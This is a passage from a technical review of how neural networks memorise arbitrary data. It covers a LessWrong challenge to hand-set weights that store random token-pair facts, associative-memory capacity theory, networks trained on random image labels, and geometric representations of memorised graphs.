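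BorisTheBrave's best hand-made designs stored only 1.58 bits per parameter, so part of the trained networks' method remains unexplained. Whole transformers may store even more per parameter than those trained networks. Liu's *Memory 2* cites a measurement of 3.6 bits per parameter by Jack Morris and colleagues, also on random data, but the networks and data differ too much for a direct comparison.

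The experiment uses a single-layer network, on the assumption that one layer is enough. BorisTheBrave suspects that language models spread recall over several layers mainly because this gives them more neurons, and that the layers interact little. However, cutting the connections between MLP layers in the athlete circuit seriously damaged its performance, so a single-layer network probably leaves out part of what a language model does.

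### A challenge to write the weights

In 2026, two researchers posted a challenge on LessWrong that asked readers to set the weights of a small network, without training it, so that it stores as many random facts as a trained network can. They reasoned that anyone who understands how a network stores facts should be able to store them in the same way without gradient descent.

The rules allow formulas, step-by-step constructions and even ridge regression, a standard formula for fitting a weighted sum to data. They forbid gradient descent and other general-purpose optimisers, because a procedure that only finds working weights does not explain them.

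The challenge is demanding in one respect, because an entry must supply actual weights, which can be checked to see whether they store the facts. The idea that early layers partly hash names was harder to test, since it was compatible with almost any result in the athlete study. Even so, a successful entry would not prove that someone understands trained networks, because quite different methods might store equally many facts. The organisers acknowledge this, and ultimately want a method whose weights and neuron activity also resemble those of trained networks.

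A commenter asked whether this understanding would be for adding facts to a model, removing them, or finding them among its other contents. One of the organisers wanted all three but cared most about finding facts. If memorised material makes up much of a language model, knowing what it usually looks like could make the weights less confusing.

The facts in the challenge have no structure. A program lists every possible pair of input tokens, shuffles the list, takes as many pairs as it needs and divides them as evenly as possible among the labels.

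The organisers first tested which parts of a transformer matter for this task by making every part optional, training every combination and recording the largest number of facts each could learn. Adding an MLP layer increased this number by between 60% and 373%, more than any other change. Attention seemed to do little beyond bringing the two tokens together, and the networks did as well or better when the organisers replaced it with a sum of two vectors, one for each token. The effective model of the athlete circuit has the same form.

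These numbers measure how many facts a network can learn through training, which may be fewer than it can hold. For example, networks with ordinary attention learned fewer facts than networks whose attention always weighted both tokens equally, although ordinary attention can also weight them equally. A commenter found a clearer case, in which one variant could learn only 504 facts through training but got 672 right when given the weights of a similar network that had learned all 672. Gradient descent had therefore failed to find weights that worked for the variant.

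For the challenge itself, the organisers removed everything except the neurons and the weights on either side of them:

hᵢ = ReLU(Eᵢ(p) + E′ᵢ(q))

score of label k = U_k1 h₁ + U_k2 h₂ + …

Here E and E′ contain the weights from the two tokens to each neuron, and U contains the weights from each neuron to each label. The network has fewer neurons than there are input tokens, so there cannot be a separate neuron for every token. When the organisers required 90% accuracy, the number of facts a trained network could hold grew as its width to the power 1.97. The number of weights grows as the square of the width, so capacity is roughly proportional to the number of weights.

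### Marking a label with silent neurons

The organisers' entry cannot use one neuron for each label, because swapped pairs of tokens cause the same problem for a single neuron as the swapped names of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan. It therefore assigns several neurons to each label, and labels share some neurons.

Ideally, the neurons assigned to a label would be active for that label's facts and inactive for all others, but this is impossible for most sets of facts. The organisers instead used a weaker condition and reversed the roles of active and inactive neurons. For every fact, all the neurons assigned to the correct label must be inactive. Other neurons may be inactive too, as long as every wrong label has at least one active neuron assigned to it.

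They chose silence because active neurons can differ in strength, so a wrong label with a few strongly active neurons might outscore the correct one. Silence is easier to check, because a silent ReLU neuron outputs exactly zero. Each label receives a weight of −2 from every neuron assigned to it and zero from the rest. The correct label scores exactly 0 because all its neurons are silent, and a wrong label scores less than 0 if any of its neurons is active.

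To choose a neuron's input weights, the method lists all the facts for which the neuron must be inactive. It gives a weight of −1 to the tokens that occur most often in the list. If a listed fact contains none of these tokens, both of its tokens get 0. All remaining tokens get 1, so the weights of the two tokens in a listed fact never add up to more than zero.

Suppose a neuron must be silent for (A, x), (A, y) and (B, z), and the method gives −1 only to A. B and z then get 0, and C, x and y get 1. The neuron's outputs are:

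| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The neuron is silent for the three listed facts, but also for (A, z), which may have a different label. If it does, other neurons have to correct the mistake. They can because each serves a different combination of labels and so has a different list.

When a neuron in this network is active for a stored fact, it rules out every label assigned to it, so a person could follow the elimination until only one label was left. This gives the intermediate state a readable meaning, but it only partly answers the question, because the labels that share a neuron have nothing in common, and a person can find out why the pair (C, x) rules them out only by consulting the neuron's list of facts.

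### How close the hand-written weights come

The organisers compared three ways of setting the weights: training all of them, writing all of them by hand, and writing the input weights by hand but training the output weights. The last of these is much easier than training the whole network, because it only has to separate fixed patterns of neuron activity with weighted sums. The table shows how far the other two methods fell short of full training:

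| | At least 90% accuracy | 100% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All weights written by hand | About 9.7 times fewer facts | Up to about 27 times fewer, with a widening gap |
| Hand-written input weights, trained output weights | About 3.5 times fewer facts | About 3.5 times fewer facts |

At 90% accuracy, the capacity of the fully hand-written network grew with its width with an exponent of 1.93, almost as fast as that of the trained network. This is partly due to the hand-written input weights, which stored significantly more facts than random input weights when both were combined with trained output weights. But a trained network stores many more facts with the same number of weights, so the organisers' method is at best an incomplete account of what training does.

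The hand-written and trained weights also look different. All the hand-written input weights are −1, 0 or 1. When the organisers trained a network on only as many facts as their method could store, its input weights formed a narrow cluster around zero and two broader clusters, one negative and one positive. The weights were much more spread out in a network trained on as many facts as it could hold, and the organisers guessed that three broad peaks had merged.

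This gives some support to the suspicion that a network is easier to interpret when it has spare capacity. It also makes the missing details of the Google DeepMind experiments more important, because a network near its capacity and one using only half of it may not be equally hard to interpret. But a tidier distribution of weights does not mean the neurons represent anything a person could name.

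The clearest difference between the hand-written and trained networks was in their neurons. The hand-written network identifies a label by which of its neurons are silent, while trained networks seem to use patterns of active neurons, with activation strengths that vary more gradually. Studying only the hand-written network would therefore give a wrong idea of what to look for in a trained one.

One of the organisers later commented that AI agents had made a lot of progress on the challenge within a few days. Writing from memory, the organiser said the agents had found hand-coded solutions about as good as the trained networks, and sometimes slightly better. The agents' next task was to find solutions that also looked like trained networks. The organiser wanted to verify the results before posting them, so they are still only a claim. If they hold up, the capacity gap in the table has closed,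 but someone would still have to check whether a person can follow the agents' method, because a program that writes good weights may be as hard to understand as the weights.

Another commenter experimented with bilinear layers, which multiply two weighted sums of the input instead of applying a ReLU. They found an efficient formula for storing facts in these layers, but adding one fact meant adjusting all the others. They could not transfer the formula to an ordinary MLP layer, but if training does something similar there, we should not expect to find any fact stored in a place of its own.

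### A lookup that anyone can read

The challenge limits the network to fewer neurons than there are input tokens. Without that limit, the organisers could write down a network that stores every entry in a random table and is easy to read. That network needs one more neuron than there are possible tokens.

One neuron is always on and outputs 1. The others are selectors, one for each possible first token. Suppose the labels are 0, 1 and 2, and the pair (A, x) has label 1. The network then works as follows:

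1. The first token, A, adds 0 to its own selector and −3 to all the others.
2. The second token, x, adds a number from 1 to 3 to every selector. The number is 1 more than the label that x would have with that selector's token, so A's selector receives 2.
3. A's selector outputs 2. The others have totals of zero or less, so they are silent.

If a is the output of the active selector, the score of label k is

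2(k + 1)a − (k + 1)²

The first part comes from the selector and the second from the neuron that is always on. With a = 2, labels 0, 1 and 2 score 3, 4 and 3, so label 1 wins. The formula works for any number of labels because it equals a² − (a − (k + 1))², which is highest when k + 1 equals a. Adding 1 to each label distinguishes label 0 from a silent neuron.

Anyone can read the stored table from the weights. The weights from the second tokens to A's selector are row A of the table, with 1 added to each entry. The hidden state is just as easy to read, because the active selector identifies the first token and the strength of its output gives the label.

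This example shows that a network can store arbitrary facts in a readable form. It is still consistent with the claim that pure lookup has no intermediate concepts, because the hidden state contains nothing but part of the question and the whole answer.

The design needs 101 neurons for a table with 100 rows and 100 columns, about four times as many as BorisTheBrave's trained networks would need. With two labels, it stores about half a bit per weight. It becomes more efficient as the number of labels grows, because each weight then holds one of many possible numbers, and the organisers think it probably comes close to the theoretical limit. A readable network therefore does not have to waste parameters, but this design also needs precise values. With 1,000 labels, the selector's output can be as high as 1,000, and an error of more than half a unit leads to the wrong label.

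A language model would struggle to find enough neurons to give every possible first token its own selector. Vocabularies often contain about 50,000 tokens. The five MLP layers of the athlete circuit have roughly that many neurons in total, with a fifth of them in each layer, so the selectors would use up all of them on a single kind of fact. A commenter on the challenge pointed out that a smaller version can cover some of the first tokens and keep every neuron silent for the others, but it stores only the table rows for the tokens it covers.

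The organisers doubt that training would produce this design. Only two neurons are active for each fact, whereas the trained networks used broader, more gradual patterns of activity. But those networks had fewer neurons than input tokens, too few for a complete set of selectors. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what training does when neurons are scarce than when they are plentiful.

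Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, designed another readable memory, which uses even more neurons. It stores facts made of a subject, a relation and an answer, such as "Jack", "was born in" and "Boston". Each token has a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and every neuron squares its input. The neuron for Jack and Boston adds up its matches with "Jack" and "was born in". If both are present, it outputs (1 + 1)² = 4 in favour of Boston, while a neuron that matches only one outputs 1.

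In an example with three people and two relations, Jack was born in Boston and worked in New York, while Alice was born in New York. When the network receives "Jack" and "was born in", Boston scores 4 because Jack's birthplace fact matches both inputs, and 2 squared is 4. New York scores 2, with 1 because Jack worked there and 1 because Alice was born there. Without the squaring, both cities would score 2.

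The memory can supply any one of a fact's three parts from the other two, so it has three neurons for every possible combination of subject and answer. A thousand subjects and a thousand answers would need three million neurons, even if the network stored only ten facts about each subject. Huang and colleagues chose this design because it simplified their proofs about how attention learns to use a memory. They note that the memory could be much more compact if its vectors were not at right angles.

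In other experiments, a pretrained MLP layer replaced the designed one, and attention learned similar patterns. Attention can therefore learn to use either kind of memory in the same way, but this result does not establish that the pretrained layer had a separate neuron for each pair.

### Storing pairs in a matrix

The theory behind the more compact designs begins with associative memory, which stores pairs of vectors in a single matrix. Each fact has a key vector k, for the question, and a value vector v, for the answer. The outer product v kᵀ is a matrix whose entries are the products of each number in v with each number in k. To store F facts, one adds up their outer products:

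W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_F k_Fᵀ

Multiplying this matrix by the key of fact i gives

W kᵢ = vᵢ (kᵢ·kᵢ) + the sum of vⱼ (kⱼ·kᵢ) over all the other facts j

The first part is the right answer, and the rest is interference. If all the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the interference is zero and recall is perfect. But a space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so this method can store no more than d facts.

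Random vectors allow many more. In 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is typically about 0.03 in size. Suppose the matrix holds 10,000 facts, each with its own random key and value. The network scores a possible answer by taking its dot product with W kᵢ. The correct answer scores about 1. A wrong answer's score is the sum of about 10,000 products, each around 0.03 × 0.03 in size with a random sign. These largely cancel, leaving a score of about 0.1 in size. The correct answer therefore scores well above the wrong ones, even with ten times as many facts as dimensions.

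With a million facts, the interference would be about as large as the signal. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, so the limit is somewhat below one fact per weight. Superposition depends on the same tolerance of small overlaps.

The matrix is hard to read because every fact changes every entry. But someone who has the list of keys and values can understand exactly how the memory works, and test whether it contains a particular pair by multiplying the matrix by the key. The pairs are the only structure in the matrix, so an analyst without the training data would see only noise, as with the polygons of memorised examples in the autoencoder.

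Nichani and colleagues showed in 2024 that transformers can use such memories efficiently. They proved that a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer can answer every question in an artificial recall task if the number of parameters in either layer grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. The transformer can also divide the facts between the two layers. The proof establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

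### From a matrix to an MLP layer

The layer that Garcia and colleagues built from random products applies the same idea to the values of hidden units instead of the original keys. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on this design, works out how many facts it can store. The central quantity is the margin, the difference between the score of the correct answer and that of a wrong one. For random keys and values, the smallest margin is at least

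1 − C √(F log F / (m d))

where m is the number of hidden units, d is the length of the vectors and C is a constant. As in the matrix memory, the 1 is the signal and the rest is interference. Doubling the number of hidden units makes room for nearly twice as many facts with the same margin. Capacity therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of weights, which is the best possible rate.

Many of the vectors in language models cluster together, unlike random ones. Garcia and colleagues extended the formula to such vectors by adding penalties for crowded keys and values. Their designs need between 10 and 104 times fewer parameters than the one by Nichani and colleagues to store the same number of random facts. The capacity of these designs grows in the same way as that of trained layers, but they still fall short by a factor of about 6 to 10.

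Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP layer can be rewritten as an associative memory. Let φ(x) be the list of hidden-unit values for input x and B the matrix of output weights, so that the layer's output is Bφ(x). Take F inputs x₁ to x_F, with outputs yᵢ = Bφ(xᵢ), and let S be the average of the matrices φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ. If S has an inverse, then for any input z,

(1/F) · Σᵢ yᵢ φ(xᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ φ(z) = B S S⁻¹ φ(z) = Bφ(z)

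The left-hand side is a memory that adds up stored outputs, each weighted by how well its stored input matches z. The inverse of S corrects for hidden units that tend to respond together. The right-hand side is the original layer.

The proof does not depend on what the layer computes. If S has an inverse, the rewriting works equally well for a layer that adds numbers modulo 113 and one that stores capitals. It therefore cannot be used to determine whether a network memorises, and neither can the identity that turns every neuron into a lookup table. The rewriting is useful for calculating capacity, but it is not evidence that training built the layer by storing one pair after another.

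Garcia and colleagues trained an attention block, froze it and inserted MLP layers of different widths that they had trained separately to store facts. Attention has to find the key among irrelevant tokens, and it passes on only an approximate copy. A layer could recall every fact from an exact key as soon as its smallest margin was above zero, but the complete transformer still made mistakes until the margin was well above zero. A memory in a real model therefore needs a large enough margin to tolerate inexact keys, and a design that works only with exact inputs is a poor candidate for how language models store facts.

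These theories also leave out the hashing step of the hash-and-lookup hypothesis, which mattered in the athlete circuit. They usually start with a separate key vector for each fact, so they explain only the lookup. The challenge on LessWrong includes both steps, because its networks receive the sum of two token vectors. Its organisers pointed out that many older theorems about memorisation do not apply to it, because those theorems assume inputs without the exact additive relations that exist among these sums.

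Shortly before publishing the challenge, the organisers found a promising design in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, an earlier paper by Dugan and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of Garcia and colleagues. The design chooses some weights at random and calculates the others by solving a system of linear equations. The layer first turns each key into a compressed code for the answer, and a final matrix expands the code. In the organisers' preliminary tests, an adapted version beat both of their own methods but fell well short of a trained network. They thought it very unlikely that gradient descent would produce anything similar.

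The final matrix uses the short compressed code, but that code is the answer in another form. For example, nothing in the design represents a property of France that would explain why its capital is Paris.

One result in the same paper applies to trained networks as well as designed ones. Dugan and colleagues measured how hard it is for a layer to produce an output that favours one answer over all the others. This is harder when the answer vectors are crowded together, and the best output for an answer is not always the answer's own vector. For example, suppose two answer vectors point the same way, one with length 1 and the other with length 2. Outputting the shorter vector gives it a score of 1 but gives the longer one a score of 2. Outputting a vector of length 1 in the opposite direction gives them −1 and −2, so the shorter one scores higher. For both kinds of layer, their measure accounted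 for more than 97% of the variation in the size needed to store a set of facts. The arrangement of the answers therefore limits both kinds in much the same way, even if they store facts differently.

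## Image networks fitted to random labels

Photographs, unlike the symbols in an arbitrary table, have content that a network can use. A network can detect edges, fur and ears in a picture of a cat even if the training set labels that picture "truck". If an experimenter assigns the labels at random, the network can fit them only by memorising them. Any structure in the hidden layers must then come from the images or from training itself, because no rule links the images to the labels.

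Random labels must be drawn from all the classes, including the correct one. If there are three classes and the experimenter always picks a wrong one, a picture of a cat has only two possible labels, so a network that recognises cats can guess right half the time instead of a third. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* by letting some random labels match the true ones.

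In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can fit random labels perfectly, which raised the question of whether networks also memorise when the labels are right. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that networks behave differently on real and random data. They trained a network from 100 different starting points, each time for a single pass through the data, and recorded how often it misclassified each image. With real labels, the network got some images right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, presumably because some fit a common pattern better. When random pixels replaced the images, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would produce. With real images and random labels, they varied more than that, which suggests that the network was still using patterns that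 images share.

Arpit and colleagues also trained a network on a mix of correct and random labels. Its accuracy on new images peaked before it had fitted the training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels. The network had learned the simple patterns first and memorised the random labels later.

### What the early layers take from the images

The first layer of an image network usually applies small sets of weights, called filters, to every patch of the image. Arpit and colleagues found visible structure in these filters even when the network was trained on random labels. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, worked out where some of that structure comes from.

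They compared the filters with the principal components of the image patches, which are the independent directions in which patches vary. In natural images, the largest component is typically overall brightness, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and others are changes from one side of the patch to the other. If Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the patches and Σ_w that of the filters, each component vᵢ satisfies

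Σₓvᵢ = σᵢ²vᵢ and Σ_w vᵢ = τᵢ²vᵢ

where σᵢ² is how much the patches vary in that direction and τᵢ² is how much the filters do. The filters therefore vary along the same directions as the images, though not by the same amounts.

The proof relies on symmetry. Neither the starting weights nor the random labels favour any direction, so only the data can make some directions special. The proof assumes that the inputs are normally distributed, but Maennel and colleagues found approximate alignment in real images too. They also found it with real labels, probably because a patch of nine pixels contains almost no information about what the whole picture shows.

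To see whether this structure was useful, they trained networks on 20,000 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. The second round was often faster than training from scratch, even after they scaled the weights back to their original size. In a small network with one convolutional layer, drawing new filters at random with the same covariance as the trained ones gave almost all of this speed-up. They then built filters for three convolutional layers from the statistics of the images, without using any labels, and these worked as well as three layers transferred from a network trained on random labels.

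The information that transferred between tasks was therefore about images in general, not the memorised labels. It consists of irrelevant macrofeatures, which a person can describe without listing examples. But this short description applies only to the filters as a group. Maennel and colleagues had to pool filters from 70 networks to show the alignment, which was not obvious in individual filters.

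In some set-ups, training on random labels slowed down later training on a new task. Maennel and colleagues traced this to neurons that had become too specialised. Many of these neurons stopped activating when the new task began, especially in later layers. Making the network wider reduced the problem.

### The depth at which memorisation appears

Stephenson and colleagues looked for the layer where memorised labels first become readable. In their main experiment, they trained the network VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with random labels on half of the images. They could then sort the hidden states for the mislabelled images by true class or by the random label used in training.

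Their measure, manifold capacity, treats the hidden states in each group as a cloud of points. If each cloud is marked + or − at random, a flat boundary is more likely to separate the two kinds when there are more dimensions. The capacity is P/N, where P is the number of clouds and N is the number of dimensions at which such a boundary exists about half the time. For 100 clouds of 50 unrelated points each, N is 2,500 and the capacity is 0.04. If the points in each cloud lie close together, fewer dimensions are enough and the capacity is higher.

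When accuracy on new images peaked, the network still grouped the mislabelled images by true class, more clearly in the deeper layers. When capacity was measured with the images grouped by random label, it was close to the minimum in every layer. The network also classified many of these images correctly, even though it was being trained to give the wrong labels.

By the end of training, the network had memorised the random labels, but its early layers had hardly changed and still grouped images by true class. The random labels became readable abruptly, from about the last two convolutional layers onwards, and there the true classes became harder to separate again. As with the corrupted sums that Doshi and colleagues studied, the network passes through a state that fits the rule before it reaches the memorised answer.

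Stephenson and colleagues then tested whether the late layers were responsible. They replaced the weights of the fully trained network's last convolutional layer with weights from earlier in training. This restored accuracy on new images to more than 90% of its peak, even though the three later layers kept their final weights.

Their explanation for why the network at first fails to learn random labels is that the weight updates from those examples cancel out. Near the start of training, images of cats labelled "cat" share features, so they push the weights in roughly the same direction. Images randomly labelled "cat" share almost nothing, so they push the weights in many directions. This explains when memorisation happens better than where it happens, because the weight updates were not noticeably smaller in the early layers.

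Half of the labels in the main experiment followed a rule, which could have kept the early layers organised by class. But Stephenson and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied that fraction widely, and in other networks. The location of memorisation is still disputed. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes a study that traced it to a few neurons spread across various layers rather than to the final layers. The two findings may be compatible, because a few neurons in an early layer could be essential for one particular image even if its random label only becomes readable much later.

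In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, and five more on the same images with one shared set of random labels. To compare layers across two networks, they looked for weighted sums of neurons in one that closely matched weighted sums in the other. The early layers were about equally similar whatever the labels. In the later layers, the networks with true labels resembled one another much more than the memorising networks did. The memorising networks were no more similar to one another than to the networks trained on true labels.

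This suggests that training does not reliably find any single way of storing the labels. It is weaker evidence that the later states have no meaning, because the addition networks that Nanda and colleagues studied used mostly different frequencies, but one description covered them all.

### Twenty networks with the same random labels

Morcos and colleagues also noticed that their memorising networks gave different outputs for new images. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, studied this in more detail with three groups of 20 networks. They trained the first group on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with true labels, the second on the same images with random labels, and the third on arrays of random pixels. Within each group, the networks differed only in their starting weights.

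For each input, a network gives a probability to every label. Attri and Guth measured disagreement among M networks by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD = H(p̄) − (1/M) · Σₘ H(pₘ)

where pₘ is the set of probabilities from network m, p̄ is the average over all networks, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. They scaled it to run from 0 to 10 for ten labels. If all 20 networks are completely unsure, both terms are 10 and the divergence is 0. If ten networks are certain of "cat" and ten of "dog", the second term is 0 and the divergence is about 3. The measure therefore separates disagreement from mere uncertainty.

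With true labels, the networks disagreed little on either training images or new ones. With random labels, they diverged for a while during training, then agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images, both their confidence and their disagreement kept growing. With random pixels, the same pattern was stronger, and disagreement was close to the level expected if the networks' top labels were independent of each other.

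The networks disagreed somewhat less when real images were given random labels. The shared structure of the images might have given the networks some common tendencies, but Attri and Guth caution that their comparison with independent choice is not a statistical test. They also report, without showing the data, that when they varied the starting weights, predictions for a new image were spread evenly over the labels.

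These results rule out a simple picture of memorisation in which every network gives a new image the label of the most similar training image and all networks measure similarity in the same way. Such networks would agree on new images. Networks could still label new images by similarity if each measured it differently.

Attri and Guth suggest that networks may not exploit any inductive bias, or built-in preference for some solutions, when they memorise. This fits the networks' predictions better than it fits their weights, because training on random labels consistently produces the alignment that Maennel and colleagues found in the weights, and that alignment is a preference.

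The disagreement also does not show whether the hidden states mean anything. One network could rely on orange in the top left corner and another on a dark background, because each feature happened to match a label by chance. The two networks would then disagree about new images, even though a person could name the feature each one uses.

### Why unrelated examples can speed up memorisation

Attri and Guth found that the larger the training set, the fewer times a network had to be trained on each image before memorising it. That number would have stayed the same if the network stored every image independently, and risen if the images competed for space in the weights.

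They trained networks on between 3,125 and 50,000 images. Each pass through the data presents every image once, so the number of passes is also the number of presentations per image. The number needed to reach 95% accuracy on n training images roughly followed

t₉₅(n) = a + b/n

In the runs with a fixed batch size (the number of images per weight update), b was between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions. The value of a, which is the limit for a very large training set, differed much more. Setting b to 75,000 gives these approximate numbers of presentations:

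| Training data | a | 3,125 examples | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

A decline is unsurprising for true labels, since each new image helps the network learn the rule. Random labels have no rule to learn, and images made of random pixels don't even share edges or textures. Training on one example must therefore somehow make it easier to memorise another, even when the two are unrelated.

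Multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of presentations, an + b, and suggests a possible explanation. Training takes a fixed number of presentations, about 75,000, plus a constant number for each example. With 108 images in each batch, the fixed part is about 700 weight updates. The networks may need this many updates to move away from their random starting weights, whatever they are learning. If so, this start-up phase would take fewer passes with a larger training set, and the network could store the examples more or less independently after that.

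Attri and Guth did not identify a mechanism, and they offer the formula only as a summary of their measurements. The formula is based on one run at each of five dataset sizes.

In the runs with a fixed batch size, a pass through the smallest dataset contained about 29 updates and a pass through the largest about 463. In another set of runs, Attri and Guth increased the batch size and learning rate in proportion to the dataset, so that every pass had about 29 updates. For true and random labels, the number of presentations still fell as the dataset grew, but it was slightly higher than with fixed batches. For random pixels, the advantage disappeared in larger datasets, and networks trained on 12,500 or more examples failed to memorise them all within 100 passes. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from the extra updates that other examples provide between presentations of the same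 one. Because batch size and learning rate changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

Arpit and colleagues had found the opposite trend, with networks needing substantially more passes to fit noise as the dataset grew. Their networks were different and may have been closer to their storage limit, where competition for space would outweigh any shared benefit.

The networks that Attri and Guth trained also have such a limit. With a fixed batch size, the width needed to fit random labels grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.4, so doubling the dataset required a network about a third wider. For random pixels, the power was between 0.5 and 0.7. A power of 0.5 would make the number of weights grow roughly in proportion to the number of examples, as it did in the networks trained on arbitrary token pairs.

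### Traces of single images in networks trained on correct labels

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave every training image a fixed random label in addition to its correct one. They trained the network on only the correct labels, and trained a single extra layer, called a head, to predict the random labels from the output of the network's last hidden layer.

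In the main experiment, a transformer learned to classify about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs using 100,000 random labels, so a guess would be right once in 100,000 tries. By the end of training, the head predicted the correct label for about 70% of the photographs.

Unlike an ordinary probe, this head can't do better than chance on new examples, because their labels are random. It has to memorise the pairs itself, using whatever the network provides. Hewitt and Liang's safeguard is to count accuracy on random labels against a probe, but Becker and colleagues use that accuracy to measure the network.

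Two controls support this. The same kind of head could not fit the labels when attached to a network with random weights. Accuracy also varied with the depth at which the head was attached, from nearly 0% after the first layer to high in the later layers. The early layers contain plenty of detail about each image, but not in a form that lets one linear layer tell a million images apart. Training the network to recognise classes apparently also makes individual images easier to identify.

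When Becker and colleagues used only ten random labels, a head with an extra hidden layer recovered far more of them than a linear head did. The 70% figure therefore describes what one type of head can extract, not the total information about individual images.

The head detects a microfeature, such as "is this particular photograph", but this does not show that the network uses it. The microfeature may not be a memory of the training set either, because a network that spread all images apart, including new ones, could also support such a head. One could check this by fitting heads to images the network had never seen.

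In a further experiment, Becker and colleagues put wrong labels on 10% of the training images and penalised the network for forming hidden states from which the head could predict the random labels. Accuracy fell on the wrongly labelled images but stayed high on the correctly labelled ones. The network therefore seems to need something like these traces to memorise exceptions, though the penalty may also have changed other properties of the hidden states.

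When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty only to the last of the 12 layers, random labels became harder to read there but easier to read from layers 2 to 6. A trace that is missing from one layer may therefore have moved to another, so it is risky to treat a depth profile as a fixed map of where a network memorises.

Removing the traces raised accuracy on new ImageNet images by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%, but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100. Becker and colleagues suggest that remembering individual images helps when a dataset has too few examples of some kinds of picture.

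Across the images in CIFAR-100, this measure had a correlation of only 0.08 with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score, which estimates how much a network's accuracy on an image depends on having trained on that image. Repeated estimates of random-label accuracy for the same image agreed closely, so noise does not explain the low correlation. An image can be easy to identify from the hidden state even if the network would have classified it correctly without training on it.

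Researchers can make all these measurements without knowing what any hidden state represents. Multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix, for example, changes what every neuron responds to but not which groups of images a flat boundary can separate. The measurements can locate the layers where random labels or individual images become readable. To learn which properties make them readable, researchers would have to examine the directions that separate the images, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition.

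## Memorised graphs whose representations acquire a geometry

A list of connections between arbitrary symbols seems a better test than labelled photographs of whether lookup leaves meaningful representations, because the symbols have no structure of their own. The strongest apparent evidence that it does comes from *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, released in 2025 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Shahriar Noroozizadeh, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and colleagues trained networks to memorise such lists and found that training had arranged the symbols' vectors into something like a map.

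### Finding a path from memorised edges

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with edges that connect pairs of them. The main experiments used path-star graphs, in which many separate paths of equal length lead from one central node, the root. One graph had 10,000 paths, each with five nodes besides the root, or about 50,000 nodes in all. Every node was an arbitrary token that carried no information about its path.

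The networks were trained on two kinds of example. Edge examples had a node as the input and one of its neighbours as the target, and they covered every edge in both directions. Path examples had the leaf, the last node of a path, as the input and the whole path from the root as the target. These covered 75% of the paths, and the researchers tested the networks on the rest. The prompt never listed any edges, so the networks had to rely on what was stored in their weights.

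The first node after the root is the hardest to name, because each later node is the next neighbour along the path. A network that stores only separate edges would need four lookups in this graph before it produced any output, starting with the leaf's neighbour, then that node's neighbour, and so on. In some runs, the researchers trained the network on the first node alone, so that it could not learn the intermediate steps from the rest of the path. They expected the chain of lookups to be extremely hard to learn, because a nearly correct chain scores no better than a wrong one and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length. A network that could not learn the chain would have to guess, and would be right once in 10,000 tries.

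Yet transformers and Mamba networks (a design without attention) named the first node for unseen leaves with perfect accuracy on some large graphs and far above chance on others. But when the researchers froze a transformer's token vectors at their random starting values, the model still failed after 50,000 passes through the data. This failure supports the idea that separate lookups are hard to chain together, although nobody has proved that for this task.

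A leaf's vector was more similar to that of the first node on its own path than to those of the first nodes on other paths. The successful networks may therefore have avoided the chain by comparing the leaf with all the root's neighbours and choosing the closest, which takes one step however long the path is.

On the large graphs, networks trained on edges in only the outward direction did poorly. On a harder graph that branched at every node, accuracy was above chance, but the task was much more difficult when the researchers kept whole branches out of the path examples.

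### Six nodes stored in two ways

Suppose six nodes form a ring, with edges A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–F and F–A. If a network stores these edges as an associative memory, with arbitrary node vectors and a weight matrix W, the score of answer v to question u is

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

where Φ(u) is the vector for u. If each node has a direction of its own, W is a table with 1 for every pair of neighbours and 0 for every other pair.

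A geometric memory scores v by the dot product Φ(u)·Φ(v), without such a table, so the vectors have to encode which nodes are neighbours. For the ring, the network can space the nodes equally around a circle of radius 1. The paper's lay summary compares associative memory to a two-column table of adjacent countries and geometric memory to an atlas.

Vectors can also have structure without forming a map. For example, each node could have six numbers, one for every edge in the ring, with 1 for the two edges it belongs to and 0 for the rest. The three methods give these scores:

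| Steps apart around the ring | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary vectors and a weight matrix | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Positions on a circle | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| One number for each edge | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each method scores neighbours higher than more distant nodes, but only the circle directly shows that A is closer to C than to D, although no training example pairs A with either. The weight matrix W contains this information indirectly, since multiplying W by itself counts the two-step routes between nodes. To use it, a network would have to learn that multiplication, which is the same chain of lookups as before.

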